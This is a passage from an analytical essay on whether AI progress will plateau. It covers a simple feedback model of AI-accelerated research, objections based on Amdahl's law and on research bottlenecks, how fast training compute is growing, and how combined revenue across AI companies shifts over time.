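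Whether the loop can sustain itself is a separate question. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models it in a July 2026 note for METR. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each point of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to a further g points. Those lead to g² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

Feedback adds 25% to progress when g is 0.2 and doubles it when g is 0.5. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress no longer depends on outside inputs.

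In September 2026 Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In this simple model, that means g is between 0.1 and 0.2 today, so feedback adds only 11% to 25%. METR's later findings suggest a stronger loop. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and g comes to about 0.4. The loop would then have to be about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. This calculation ignores the delay between rounds of improvement and applies only to the well-specified tasks that METR measured. Still, it suggests that Naam underestimated the loop's current strength for that kind of work, at the company where AI seems to help most.

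Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require g to keep rising faster than research gets harder, and one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether it will.

Narayanan objects that automating research tasks doesn't automate progress. *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the number of papers has grown exponentially without a matching growth in progress, so a tool that produces papers faster may do nothing about the bottleneck. Amdahl's law implies a similar limit for AI research. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and couldn't help with the rest, the researcher would be five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with at least 90% of the work.

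The remaining work is likely to be the hardest to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. METR found similar weaknesses in its November tests, in which its staff judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. But Narayanan's objection is stronger against counts of automated tasks than against METR's estimate, which is based on how much the resulting models improved.

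On balance, feedback makes a plateau less likely over the next few years in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. There is little evidence either way so far for work that depends on judgement. Feedback could also make a plateau arrive earlier, because researchers who work faster run out of easy ideas sooner.

### Inputs that grow much faster

Chip research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Research on corn seed grew about 8% a year over a similar period. The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so it takes 22 months to grow as much as chip research did in 43 years. Spending on the largest training runs grows more slowly than compute because hardware is getting cheaper, but it still grows 18-fold in about two and a half years.

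This difference makes an early plateau more likely. A chip maker whose research budget grew 7% a year had decades to find new customers before the cost became a problem, and governments and universities had time to train more engineers. AI developers have to find the money, chips and power for each 18-fold increase within one or two generations of models. Earlier technologies may therefore be a fair guide to what stops a trend, but forecasts based on them will tend to predict the plateau too late.

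So far, revenue has grown quickly enough to pay for much of the increase. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

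Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total depends increasingly on the faster-growing company, whose growth is harder to sustain. If Anthropic's growth fell to OpenAI's rate, the money available for compute would still grow several-fold a year, but might no longer keep pace with training compute that grows fivefold a year.
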